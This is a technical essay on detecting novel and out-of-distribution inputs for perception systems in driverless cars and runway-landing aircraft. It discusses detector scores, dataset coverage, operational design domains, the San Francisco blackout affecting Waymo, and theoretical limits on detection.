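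Neither depends on whether the true answer is among the classes. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits and gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It assigned about 4,000 of them to a digit with a probability of at least 0.95. A known remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by a constant before applying the softmax. Dividing by 3 spread the probabilities out enough that a threshold of 0.6 filtered out much of the clothing and kept most of the digits.

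### The case against detectors built on a classifier

Li and colleagues argue that better thresholds and formulas cannot fix this approach. A classifier learns whatever separates its own classes from one another, and its training doesn't reward it for learning what distinguishes those classes from everything else.

In one experiment, a network was trained on only the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. It labelled about 95% of new images from these classes correctly. It was then shown images of dogs. A network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks without using the details that distinguish cats from dogs, and the features of the dogs almost entirely overlapped those of the cats. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.537, which means it would rank the dog as more novel in about 54 of 100 pairs of a dog and an image from a familiar class.

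The fault could lie in the score or in the features. To separate the two, Li and colleagues built what they call an oracle, a linear classifier trained on the features of images labeled as familiar or outside. They used four networks trained on ImageNet and three collections of outside images: photographs of textures, photographs of plants and animals, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains objects from classes close to ImageNet's own. On the harder collections, even the oracle could not cleanly separate the two groups. Li and colleagues call the shortfall in its AUROC irreducible for any detector that uses those features. That is slightly too strong, because a more flexible classifier might separate the groups better than a linear one using the same features. Still, a real detector, which is trained without the outside images, is unlikely to do better than one trained on thousands of them.

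The Mahalanobis score also fell well short of the oracle. Much of the gap came from features that vary for reasons unrelated to novelty. When Li and colleagues used the outside images to choose the most informative directions in feature space, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions that helped with one outside collection made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know which outside inputs will appear can't choose the directions in advance.

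Confidence scores can be low for images from the training distribution and high for images from outside it. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a good classifier should give them low confidence. Separating these photographs from ImageNet-OOD by confidence gave an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks also often gave high confidence to pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class. Across 14 networks and the three outside collections, a softmax threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of the outside ones.

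### The remedies

Li and colleagues tested the usual improvements one by one.

| Remedy | What happened |
|---|---|
| Add a distance score to a confidence score | Better on textures for some networks, no consistent gain on the other collections |
| Outlier exposure: train the network to be undecided on a set of outside images | Better on most new classes, but accuracy on familiar classes under covariate shift fell by over 10% |
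| Measure the uncertainty about the network's own parameters | Detection got worse as the familiar training data grew |
| Add an "other" class, trained on cups and skyscrapers | Recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice |
| Larger networks and more training data | Steady gains, with errors remaining at the largest size |

The drawback of outlier exposure matters most for a vehicle, whose perception model should keep working in mild haze or on a noisy image. Training the model to give uncertain predictions on unfamiliar images damaged that ability. The result on parameter uncertainty makes sense if we imagine unlimited familiar data, which would remove all uncertainty about the parameters even though images unlike that data would still exist.

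The two familiar classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the "other" class failed because a hamster has more in common with a porcupine than with a skyscraper. An "other" class works if the developers can predict what novel inputs will be like, which they mostly cannot do on a public road.

The largest network was a version of DINOv2, an image model pretrained on internet data without labels. With this network, the softmax threshold still let through 56% of outside images on ImageNet-OOD, compared with 77% for a standard mid-sized network. The oracle's shortfall remained above 5%.

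Later results from a separate project support the main finding. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) audits another detector and describes its results as complementary to those of Li and colleagues. In 19 test settings with documents, text and images, a classifier given the labels separated familiar from outside inputs with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted to familiar data alone closed the gap with that classifier. The paper also shows that a benchmark can be at fault. The audited detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, far worse than chance, because the test counted memos as novel. The detector had correctly ranked them as familiar, since both the network's training data and the detector's reference data contained memos. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911.

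### Detectors built on large pretrained models

The dog experiment depends on a network that has never needed to tell cats from dogs. A model pretrained on a large, varied collection of images has probably learned the difference, and recent detectors use this. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) used DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, without further training. They fitted a single bell curve to the features of the familiar images, ignoring their classes, and used the Mahalanobis score. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and the similar pictures of CIFAR-100 as the novel ones, the AUROC rose from 0.864 with the smallest version of DINOv3 to 0.970 with the largest. On two harder tests with 200 ImageNet classes, the largest version reached 0.865 and 0.908.

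These large improvements weaken the claim that features must overlap, but detectors still miss some novel images. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, at an AUROC of 0.908, a threshold that passes 95% of familiar images also passes about 40% of novel ones.

Barkley and colleagues also found that a much more elaborate detector did no better than the Mahalanobis score on the largest models, and concluded that the formula matters less as models grow. That may not hold for every model. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares many scores on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. On the ImageNet-54 test, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.815, an established score designed for CLIP had 0.934, and the paper's own method had 0.984.

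These high scores are hard to interpret because the pretraining data may have included the supposedly novel images or very similar ones. Li and colleagues found that detection improved sharply for networks whose pretraining data included the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD was drawn. Anthony and colleagues left such models out of their study because of this possible overlap. The overlap may even help a developer, since a model that has seen many dogs gives a detector more information to use. But because of it, results on web photographs may not hold for frames from a downward-facing drone camera, which are much rarer on the web.

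### Density and reconstruction

Perhaps the detector should ignore classes altogether and estimate the training distribution itself. A generative model fitted to the training images can assign a probability density, *p*_θ(*x*), to any new image. The natural score is

*s*(*x*) = −log *p*_θ(*x*)

and a high score means that the image lies where the model puts little probability. This looks much closer to the definition of an out-of-distribution input than anything a classifier provides.

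In the first careful tests, generative models assigned higher density to unfamiliar images than to images like those they were trained on. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) fitted a model to the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 and then scored photographs of house numbers. It reported the results in bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode one colour value, where fewer bits mean higher density. New CIFAR-10 images needed 3.46 bits and house numbers only 2.39. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so on average the model gave a house number a density about 2^3,300 times that of a new CIFAR-10 image. Two other types of generative model gave the same result, but the problem did not occur when a model was fitted to house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10.

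A second paper by largely the same team, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* by Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), proposed an explanation. In many dimensions, most samples fall away from the point of highest density. For example, nearly all samples from a standard bell curve in *d* dimensions lie about √*d* from the centre, although the density is highest at the centre. The team therefore tested whether an image's density was typical of the training data instead of merely high, and this detected the outside images in several of the difficult cases. In the comparison that Barkley and colleagues compiled, however, the typicality test has an AUROC of 0.870 for house numbers but only 0.548 for CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues add that the test depends on what one measures. The centre of the bell curve is highly atypical in its distance from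 zero, but the average of its coordinates is exactly what one would expect of a sample.

One might hope that a perfect density model would solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, proved that it would not, because density depends on the units in which one writes the data. If *f* re-encodes each *x* without losing information, the density becomes

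*p*_f(X)(*f*(*x*)) = *p*_X(*x*) · |∂*f*/∂*x*|⁻¹

The last factor accounts for stretching: where *f* spreads points apart the density falls, and where it squeezes them together the density rises.

Changing the scale used for pixel values can change which ones look anomalous. In a one-pixel camera, let the stored value *x* run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) with density 2*x*, so that bright values are common. A dark value of 0.1 has density 0.2 and a bright value of 0.9 has density 1.8, so the dark pixel looks anomalous. Cameras don't store light intensity directly, but raising the stored value to a power of about 2.2 recovers it. In units of intensity, the same dark pixel has density 1.44 and the bright one 0.93, so the bright pixel now looks anomalous, even though the scene, the camera and the information are unchanged.

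Le Lan and Dinh showed that for practically any ranking of the inputs, some lossless re-encoding gives densities that produce that ranking. Typicality has the same weakness, since it relies on density. A density score may still work in a particular encoding, but its success then depends partly on that encoding, which usually wasn't chosen for that purpose.

A ratio of two densities avoids the problem, because the stretching factor cancels. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input came from outside are proportional to

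*p*(*x* | outside) / *p*(*x* | training)

and a density model supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues give an example with one variable, in which familiar data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and outside data one centred on 2, both with a variance of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because it also treats large negative values as suspicious. A terrible model, centred far to the left, gives 0.92, the best possible, because its density falls steadily towards the side where the outside data are. The better detector is the worse model, and only someone who knew where the outside data lay would have chosen it.

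Some developers try to supply the missing numerator. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes detectors that use a language model to suggest classes that might turn up. These guesses do not always improve detection. On ImageNet-54 with the standard CLIP model, one such detector had an AUROC of 0.903, compared with 0.934 for the established score, which uses no guesses.

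Reconstruction detectors avoid densities. They train a model *g* to compress and rebuild the training images, or to restore them after adding noise or hiding a part, and score the error:

*s*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *g*(*x*)‖²

The score measures how poorly the model rebuilds an image, which is not quite the same as how novel the image is. Li and colleagues found that a large model trained on ImageNet often restored noisy pictures of textures accurately, though it had never trained on them. Results also vary greatly between tests. In a comparison by Barkley and colleagues, a detector that hides parts of the image and fills them in has an AUROC of 0.992 for house numbers against CIFAR-10, but 0.557 for photographs of faces. Another detector, which adds noise and removes it, has an AUROC of only 0.390 for the house numbers.

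### What the formulas leave out

Suppose the authority that approved the runway detector narrows the permitted descent path from 2.2°–3.8° to 2.5°–3.5°. An approach at 3.7° now falls outside the domain, but every image's novelty score stays the same, because the formulas use training images, features, logits and fitted densities, but neither the descent angle nor the set *D*. A statistical guarantee on the score would not change this, since it would limit how often the novelty detector rejects familiar inputs, whatever the written domain permits.

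The developers could delete the steeper approaches from the training data and refit the detector. The new scores would reflect the new limit only to the extent that an approach at 3.7° looks different from one at 3.4°. A rule that compares the measured angle with 3.5° works even if the two approaches look the same.

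## Why do novel inputs arise inside the domain?

No written condition excluded the overturned truck near Munich, but its image was novel because the training data contained nothing like it. Training data can fail to cover a domain in several ways. Developers may never have recorded two permitted conditions together. An object may be too rare to have appeared in the data, or it may not have existed when the data was collected. A different camera can also make images of a familiar scene differ from those in the training data.

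### Combinations that nobody recorded

If a domain has ten attributes, such as weather and road type, and each has four permitted values, its specification has only 40 entries but permits 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Recording each combination for one minute would take almost two years of continuous driving, and an eleventh attribute with four values would raise that to almost eight years.

Some combinations of features are impossible. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023), which describes a method for analysing recorded test drives, starts with 2ⁿ classes of situation for *n* yes-or-no features and then accounts for dependencies between them. For example, overtaking requires more than one lane.

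Some combinations are much rarer than others. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a dataset in which 4% of the data come from rural roads, 9% from night driving and 5% from snow or ice. None of these conditions is very rare alone. If they were independent, a snowy or icy rural road at night would make up 0.04 × 0.09 × 0.05 = 0.018% of the data, or nine scenes in 50,000. With a fourth independent condition that holds in one scene out of twenty, the expected number would fall below one.

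The aviation regulator EASA wants developers to show before approval that their test data cover the whole domain of the learned component, but it leaves open how to demonstrate that. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, divide each parameter into intervals and require at least one test in every relevant combination of intervals. Their example is a collision-avoidance system that takes numbers instead of images as input. It uses 100 intervals for relative altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed and 60 for the time to closest approach. These four quantities alone give 6,144,000 combinations, so the team's 1.97 million existing records could cover at most a third of them.

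Physical limits rule out many of the remaining combinations. For example, an aircraft far above can no longer become a threat if the closest approach is seconds away. The team used such arguments to cut the space by roughly 60% and list the combinations still to be tested. They acknowledge that a test in every interval doesn't guarantee correct behaviour throughout that interval. A list for a camera could never be complete. Abrecht and colleagues point out that the possibilities become practically infinite once one describes colour, texture and lighting.

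### Estimating the share of unseen types

Developers can estimate how much they have missed without knowing what it is. The method goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, and Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply it to machine learning. Sort *n* recorded scenes into types and count the types that occur exactly once, *f*₁. Then

probability that the next scene is of an unseen type ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

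If we remove one scene from the collection at random, its type is missing from the remaining scenes only when it is one of the *f*₁ types seen once, which has probability *f*₁/*n*. A new scene relates to the full collection in almost the same way as the removed scene relates to the rest, so the probability that its type is new is about *f*₁/*n*.

If a team has 50,000 scenes and 400 scene types occur only once, the estimated chance that the next scene is of a type absent from the data is 400/50,000, or 0.8%. A car that meets one scene every ten seconds, or 360 an hour, would encounter about three such scenes an hour without leaving its domain.

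Average accuracy would hardly reveal the problem. If the model is right on 99% of scenes of known types and 50% of the others, its overall accuracy is 0.992 × 99% + 0.008 × 50% = 98.6%.

The estimate assumes that the scenes are independent draws from the same distribution the car will meet in service. Scenes from driving footage are far from independent. If every encounter lasts at least 30 seconds and the team stores a scene every 10 seconds, each type appears several times in a row, so no type occurs exactly once and the estimate is zero however much is missing. The team should count separate encounters instead of stored scenes. It also can't apply the estimate to another city or season.

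The estimate also depends on how finely one divides scenes into types. Pal and colleagues studied body-worn sensors that recognise activities such as walking. When they subdivided 14 activities by sensor tilt and movement intensity, they found 78 states in the same data, and a larger share of the data fell in states with few examples. If every scene counts as its own type, *f*₁ equals *n* and the estimate is 100%.

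A team can also ask how many scenes it needs before every type above a given frequency has probably appeared, as *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) does. At most 10,000 types can each make up at least one scene in 10,000, and about 122,000 independent scenes are enough to see all of them with 95% confidence. Any number of rarer types may still be missing.

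### Unknown objects on permitted roads

Road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) cites these figures to explain why perception researchers build datasets of objects lying on roads.

One of the first was Lost and Found, from 2016, which shows obstacles on streets in Germany. It uses the same camera arrangement as Cityscapes, a standard collection of street scenes for training. Published counts of its obstacle types differ. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) gives nine, *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) gives 37, and a table by Nekrasov and colleagues lists 42. An estimate based on types seen only once would vary with the count used.

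Chan and colleagues also found that the anomalies in Lost and Found include children and bicycles, although both appear in the Cityscapes training data. Their own obstacle dataset has 327 images with 31 kinds of object, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. The road itself is familiar, and a domain that includes streets in daylight still includes a street with a tree stump on it. The task is to mark anything on the road that the car can't drive over, whether or not it belongs to a known class, because the car needs a road free of every hazard.

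The average obstacle in this dataset covers about 0.1% of the image. It would barely change whole-image measurements such as brightness, so a detector that relies on them could score the image as ordinary even with an unfamiliar object directly ahead.

Nekrasov and colleagues added a laser scanner and drove for several hours looking for debris, marking what they came across, such as a bucket on a highway. Only two of their 70 annotated sequences with unknown objects came from such chance finds. For the other 68, they placed objects on quiet roads while spotters watched for traffic. This suggests that a team would have to drive for a long time to collect many of these cases naturally.

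They then tested five ways of detecting the objects. A scan has about 100,000 points, of which only a few dozen belong to the unknown object. No method found more than 26% of the objects, counting an object as found if the predicted and true regions overlapped by more than half. In one scan the model confidently labelled a chair as a vehicle, though a car that brakes for vehicles might still stop for the chair. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) makes the test harder by combining unknown objects with varied weather.

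Ordinary parts of the domain can be missing from the data. Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026), in *Towards Safer Cities*, note that current perception datasets, most of which come from passenger cars, largely lack the bridges, underpasses and overhanging branches that matter to a tall truck. They propose comparing the intended domain with a dataset's contents, then using OpenStreetMap to find suitable places to record. This works for cobbled streets and tram crossings, but no such database lists temporary changes to the road, so a team can record those only when it happens to encounter them.

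### New objects and changed cameras

Some gaps in the data appear only after collection has ended. A domain that allowed city streets with other road users included electric scooters as soon as they appeared, without amendment. Collecting more data beforehand would not have helped, because there were none on the streets to record. Abrecht and colleagues give changing fashions as another cause of such drift. Developers can only watch for new cases while the system is in service and update the data.

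These causes all concern the situation, *w*, in the earlier formula *x* = *h*(*w*, *ε*). An input can also become novel because the sensor or its processing, *h*, has changed. Abrecht and colleagues mention an ageing sensor, a different camera and different normalisation of pixel values. Hodge and colleagues mention a worn mounting that lets the camera vibrate, and a module that reports the temperature in Celsius to a system designed for Fahrenheit, so that a mild 20 °C is treated as 20 °F, a hard frost.

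Moving a model to another vehicle can also produce novel inputs inside the domain. Kroth and colleagues warn that a truck's higher viewpoint may make a model trained on passenger-car data less reliable. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, applies one set of conditions to two vehicles, the Jaguar I-PACE and the Ojai, in its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026). Images from one vehicle could be novel to a perception model trained only on images from the other, even on the same street in the same weather. Abrecht and colleagues note that careful use of several cameras and mounting positions in the training data reduces this risk.

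### Is there a natural boundary of familiarity?

One possible way to define the range of familiar inputs is to use the convex hull of the training data, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. An input inside the hull lies between known examples, and this definition doesn't require anyone to choose a threshold.

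Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) showed in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that new images almost never lie inside the convex hull of the training images. To lie inside it, an image must fall within the training range on every feature. If one feature is measured in 100 training images, the value for a new image from the same distribution falls between the smallest and largest of the 100 with probability 99/101, or about 98%. For 100 independent features, the probability that every value falls within its range is (99/101)¹⁰⁰, or about 14%. The convex hull is smaller than the box formed by those ranges, so the probability of landing inside it is lower still.

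If points are spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions, it takes roughly 2^(*d*/2)/*d* training points to enclose a new one. With *d* = 100, that is about 11 trillion. Even a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions.

Most test images can fall outside the hull of the training images even when the hull is computed from a network's features instead of pixels. Balestriero and colleagues took features from a network trained on ImageNet and measured the share of ImageNet test images inside the hull. It was 90% with 10 of the 512 features, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. Because networks often classify images outside the hull correctly, the researchers concluded that being outside it is not a sign of error.

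Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the features contain fewer independent quantities than there are features. He compressed the 128 features of small image classifiers to eight, and sometimes four, with almost no loss of accuracy. In the compressed space, the vast majority of test images were inside the hull. How close test images were to training examples predicted accuracy better than whether they were inside the hull.

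So whether a test image is outside the training data can depend on the features used to describe it. Guérin and colleagues go a little far in inferring from the hull result that only the training images themselves are unambiguously in-distribution, since a distance threshold can be usable. But the engineer has to choose the features as well as the threshold.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

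On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at or in the middle of intersections.

The outage was a rare event inside the domain of Waymo's cars. The conditions that the state had approved a month earlier allow driverless operation on all types of road, at all speed limits and at all hours. Waymo excludes driverless operation in widespread snow or ice and limits service to a mapped area, but it does not require working traffic lights.

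Waymo had prepared for dark traffic signals. According to its filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026), its cars treat them as four-way stops but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed. This worked without notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars waited at the intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

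Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of Waymo's cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, though not all because of dark signals. Waymo's earlier account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), reports that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. All of these figures come from Waymo itself.

Neither account shows that the camera images were novel. The designers had foreseen a single dark signal. The number of signals dark at once was unusual, and no single frame contains that information. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out.

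### Shrinking the domain by accident

It may seem cautious to treat every unfamiliar input as a departure from the domain. With a novelty detector that has score *s* and threshold *τ*, however, this replaces the written domain *D* with

*D*′ = {*w* in *D* : *s*(*h*(*w*, *ε*)) ≤ *τ*}

Nobody wrote *D*′ down or approved it. It depends on which scenes the team happened to record, and it changes whenever someone refits the detector or adjusts the threshold. Because *ε* varies between exposures, a parked car could leave *D*′ and re-enter it from one frame to the next. If the threshold rejects 5% of familiar scenes, a car that encounters 360 such scenes an hour would be counted as leaving its domain about 18 times an hour on ordinary roads.

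Counting unfamiliar combinations as outside the domain would also hide gaps in the data. Stefani and colleagues list the permitted combinations that still need testing. Many of these would drop off the list without being tested, and the coverage figure would rise without any improvement in the system.

A developer may have good reasons to narrow a domain, but doing so affects other people. California's vehicle regulator, the DMV, requires manufacturers seeking a deployment permit to identify the domain and describe common conditions in which their vehicles could not operate. Waymo kept streets with dark traffic signals inside its domain and changed its software and procedures. It could instead have proposed excluding those streets. It would then have needed a way to recognise an outage and get hundreds of cars safely off the road, and the city could have planned for their absence.

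An unfamiliar input can still be a reason to slow down, stop or ask for help. A car should brake for a chair on the road however the event is logged. Logging it as a novel input inside the domain gives the developers a failure to investigate or a gap to fill, whereas logging it as a domain exit treats the chair as something the system was never supposed to handle.

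## How can a situation outside the domain look familiar?

A car approved only for the Munich area can drive on to Nuremberg without raising its novelty score. This can happen in three ways. The violation may leave little or no trace in the image. The training data may include examples from outside the domain. Or the network may have learned to ignore the evidence.

### Conditions that leave little trace

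Cheng and colleagues doubt that a standard detector can tell Munich from other German cities, although the image sometimes contains clues. A motorway sign may name the next town, and German number plates begin with a code for the district of registration, such as M for Munich and N for Nuremberg. But most frames show no legible sign, and cars with Munich plates also drive in Nuremberg. A general novelty score isn't designed to give these details much weight, since a sign for one town looks very much like a sign for another.

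Other conditions leave no trace at all in a single frame:

- **Legal permission.** If a city's permit for driverless cars expires at midnight, the street looks the same at 23:59 and at 00:01.
- **A map boundary.** The road surface doesn't change where a geofence crosses it.
- **A speed limit.** With a short exposure, a frame taken at 58 km/h can be identical to one taken at 62 km/h.

Restrictions of place and time are common in written domains, though the time of day at least affects the light.

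Cheng and colleagues propose a remedy, which is to define the domain by visible attributes. This works if "Munich" was shorthand for something like streets with tram tracks. It doesn't work if the operator chose Munich because its permit or detailed map covers only that area, since no visible attribute can replace that restriction.

### Training data from outside the domain

Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) built *LARD*, the dataset used in the landing experiment, because they could find no open collection of images of runways seen from an approaching aircraft. They generated most of the images with Google Earth Studio, which renders views from satellite imagery. The training set has 14,433 synthetic images of 32 runways at 16 airports.

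A view is inside the approach cone, or landing cone, when all six of these quantities are in range:

| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach to the aiming point, 300 m beyond the start of the runway | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Descent path angle | 2.2° to 3.8° |
| Sideways angle from the runway's centreline | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw, relative to the runway's heading | −10° to 10° |
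| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |

Ducoffe and colleagues describe the positions they fed to the image generator as lying within this cone. Yet only 7,868 of the 12,212 images that Dario and colleagues used (64%) were inside it. (The other images in the full set probably show five runways that Ducoffe and colleagues reserved for comparing synthetic and real pictures.)

The way the generator chose its views is a likely cause. It added Gaussian noise to the centre of each range, and the tails of a Gaussian (a bell curve) extend past any limit. The chance that an image falls outside at least one range grows with the number of quantities. If each of the six independently stayed in range 93% of the time, only about 65% (0.93⁶) of the images would meet all six conditions.

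Dario and colleagues could delete the 4,344 forbidden views only because each synthetic image comes with a record of the aircraft's position and attitude. LARD also contains 103 frames from videos of real landings, which have no such record. Ducoffe and colleagues count these frames as inside the cone "by definition", because they were filmed from commercial aircraft. That is plausible for most of the frames, but nobody can check them against the six ranges.

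Road data can have the same problem. Cheng and colleagues describe a carmaker that first sells its sensors in a driver assistance feature, which owners may use in all reasonable situations, and later upgrades the cars to automated driving in a restricted domain. Footage from outside that domain is valuable for testing whether a detector can tell when the car has left it. But if the developers also fit the detector to this footage, the detector will learn to treat situations outside the domain as familiar.

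Developers may have good reason to train the perception model on situations just outside the domain. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) extended the dataset to about 110,000 images from five sources and separately labelled runways for which the aircraft was slightly outside the cone. They then trained one detector to find only the permitted runways and another to find those just outside the cone as well.

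The test images contained 8,178 runways just outside the cone. The detector trained on both kinds of runway found 7,808 of them, so it would probably be more useful to an aircraft that had strayed slightly. Its score on the permitted runways alone fell from 0.70 to 0.63, largely because every detection of another runway counts as a mistake. The first detector still found 4,632 of these runways, though its training labels included none. Runways just outside the cone evidently look much like those just inside, so deleting the forbidden images won't necessarily make a detector reject similar ones.

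LARD 2.0 also redefines the cone, allowing descent paths from 1.8° to 5.2°, so a 4.5° approach that was outside the 2023 cone can be inside the 2026 one.

### Evidence that the network has learned to ignore

Some evidence is present in the image but missing from the network's features. In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) sort the contents of a runway image by how much they should matter to a detector. The runway's shape and main markings are essential. The colour of the surrounding vegetation, the season, and any nearby buildings, mountains or water should not affect the result. If a model relies on them, Cappi and colleagues regard this as a bias that developers should remove, for instance by changing the training data.

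This is good advice for detecting runways, because a detector should recognize a runway whether the grass around it is green or brown. But if the domain allows only certain airports, or only summer flights, the mountains and the brown grass are evidence that the aircraft has left the domain. The more closely the developers follow the advice, the less of that evidence remains in the features.

Developers often encourage this kind of invariance through data augmentation. They add altered copies of the training images, such as darker or rotated ones, and keep the original labels. The network learns to give the same answer for all the copies, and its features may become the same too. If two images *x*₁ and *x*₂ have identical features, *e*(*x*₁) = *e*(*x*₂), then every score computed from those features is also identical, including the Mahalanobis distance, the softmax probability and the energy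 score. Li and colleagues conclude that using a classifier's predictions to signal a covariate shift is "directly at odds" with designing the classifier to generalise well.

Learned invariance rarely removes all the evidence that a situation is outside the domain. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) reports that networks trained with augmentation learn invariance, but that it carries over only mildly to data unlike the training set. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023) found that learned invariance deteriorated rapidly even when the data drifted slightly. The features of unusual images may therefore retain some of that evidence. This probably doesn't help much with a familiar-looking image from outside the domain, because learned invariance is most reliable on images like those used in training.

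This evidence is still in the image, unlike a permit's expiry time, so a monitor that reads the pixels directly or a second network trained to recognise the season could recover it.

### The limit on any test of the input

How well could the best possible detector do? Let *P* be the distribution of inputs produced by situations inside the domain, and *Q* the distribution of inputs produced by situations outside it. However complicated a test is, if it uses only the input, it amounts to a set *A* of inputs that trigger an alarm. Its two error rates are

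false alarm rate = *P*(*A*)

miss rate = 1 − *Q*(*A*)

and their sum is

false alarm rate + miss rate = 1 − (*Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*))

To make the sum small, the test needs a set *A* that is common outside the domain and rare inside it. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = max over all sets *A* of |*Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*)|

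It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Since no set can do better than this maximum,

false alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV(*P*, *Q*)

The test that reaches this minimum raises an alarm for every input more probable under *Q* than under *P*. *DOCTOR* (2021), a paper about detecting a classifier's mistakes, proves the same result for that task. A test that raises some alarms at random can't go below the minimum, because its error rates are averages of the error rates of tests that don't use randomness.

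Suppose that, both near Munich and elsewhere, 80% of frames contain no clue to the car's location. The other 20% contain a clear clue, such as a legible road sign, that is always correct. The two distributions of frames are identical on the 80% and don't overlap on the rest, so the total variation distance between them is 0.2.

The best test without false alarms flags only the frames with a clue to another place, and misses the 80% of outside frames that have no clue. If the developers accept a false alarm rate of 1%, the test can also guess, flagging a random one in 80 of the frames without a clue. It then misses 79% of outside frames, which is exactly the limit, since 0.01 + 0.79 = 1 − 0.2.

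With other distributions, the result can be worse than the limit. Suppose inside and outside inputs differ only by a shift in one measured quantity, which follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups. A distance of 0.2 then corresponds to a shift of about half a standard deviation, and a test with 1% false alarms misses 97% of the outside inputs. The sum of the two error rates is smallest when both are 40%, and a test with those rates would be useless in a vehicle.

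A larger network or a better score can't get below the limit, because each is only a way of choosing *A*. The three causes differ in how they relate to this limit. Cleaning the training data or reading pixels instead of features can bring a detector closer to the limit set by *P* and *Q*, but not below it. If the detector uses only a network's features, the limit may be higher, because processing an image can make the two distributions more alike but never less alike.

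The distance depends on which situations count as outside the domain and how often each occurs. If nine exits in ten lead into deep snow and one in ten leads to Nuremberg, a monitor that catches every snowy frame but misses 79% of the Nuremberg frames has an overall miss rate of only 7.9%. An engineer who saw only that figure could overlook how poorly the monitor detects exits to Nuremberg. The limit applies separately to each kind of exit, so engineers should report a miss rate for each.

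In practice, nobody knows *P* and *Q* exactly. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) describes how to estimate the distance between them by training a classifier to tell samples from *P* and *Q* apart. If the classifier succeeds on new examples, the distance must be at least a certain size. If it fails, the distance may be small, or a better classifier might have found a difference. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that the image lacks the information. The evidence is much stronger when the way the images are produced rules out a difference, as with the permit that expires at midnight.

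### When more frames help

The same limit applies to a sequence of frames treated as one input. The distance between the distributions of sequences can be much larger than the distance between the distributions of single frames.

If each frame in the Munich example independently had an 80% chance of showing no clue, a monitor that checked 21 frames would miss about 0.9% of exits (0.8²¹) and raise no false alarms. The bell-curve example requires more measurements. With a 1% false-alarm rate, averaging 25 independent measurements still leaves a 42% miss rate, while averaging 100 reduces it to 0.3%.

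As a rule of thumb, reliable detection takes on the order of 1/*δ*² independent samples, where *δ* is the distance for one sample. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) cites this result in discussing the similar problem of telling a student's writing from a machine's. For a distance of 0.2, 1/*δ*² is 25, though the number needed in practice can be several times that.

Consecutive video frames, however, are not independent. If the first of 21 frames taken within a second has no sign in it, the others probably don't either. In the extreme case, 80% of drives contain no clue and the other 20% contain one in every frame. The distance for the sequence is then still 0.2, however many frames the monitor reads.

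Ambiguity of this kind can last for an entire landing. For example, a runway might slope down by 0.6° away from the aircraft, a gradient of about 1%. An approach to it at 4.1°, which is outside the 2023 cone, can produce the same runway outline in the image as a permitted approach at 3.5° to a level runway. The outline depends on the angle between the flight path and the runway's surface, which is 3.5° in both cases. Both outlines grow in the same way as the aircraft descends, so later frames don't resolve the ambiguity. A visible horizon would, but hills behind the airport may hide it. Cappi and colleagues list runway slope among the details that the domain of a landing system may have to specify.

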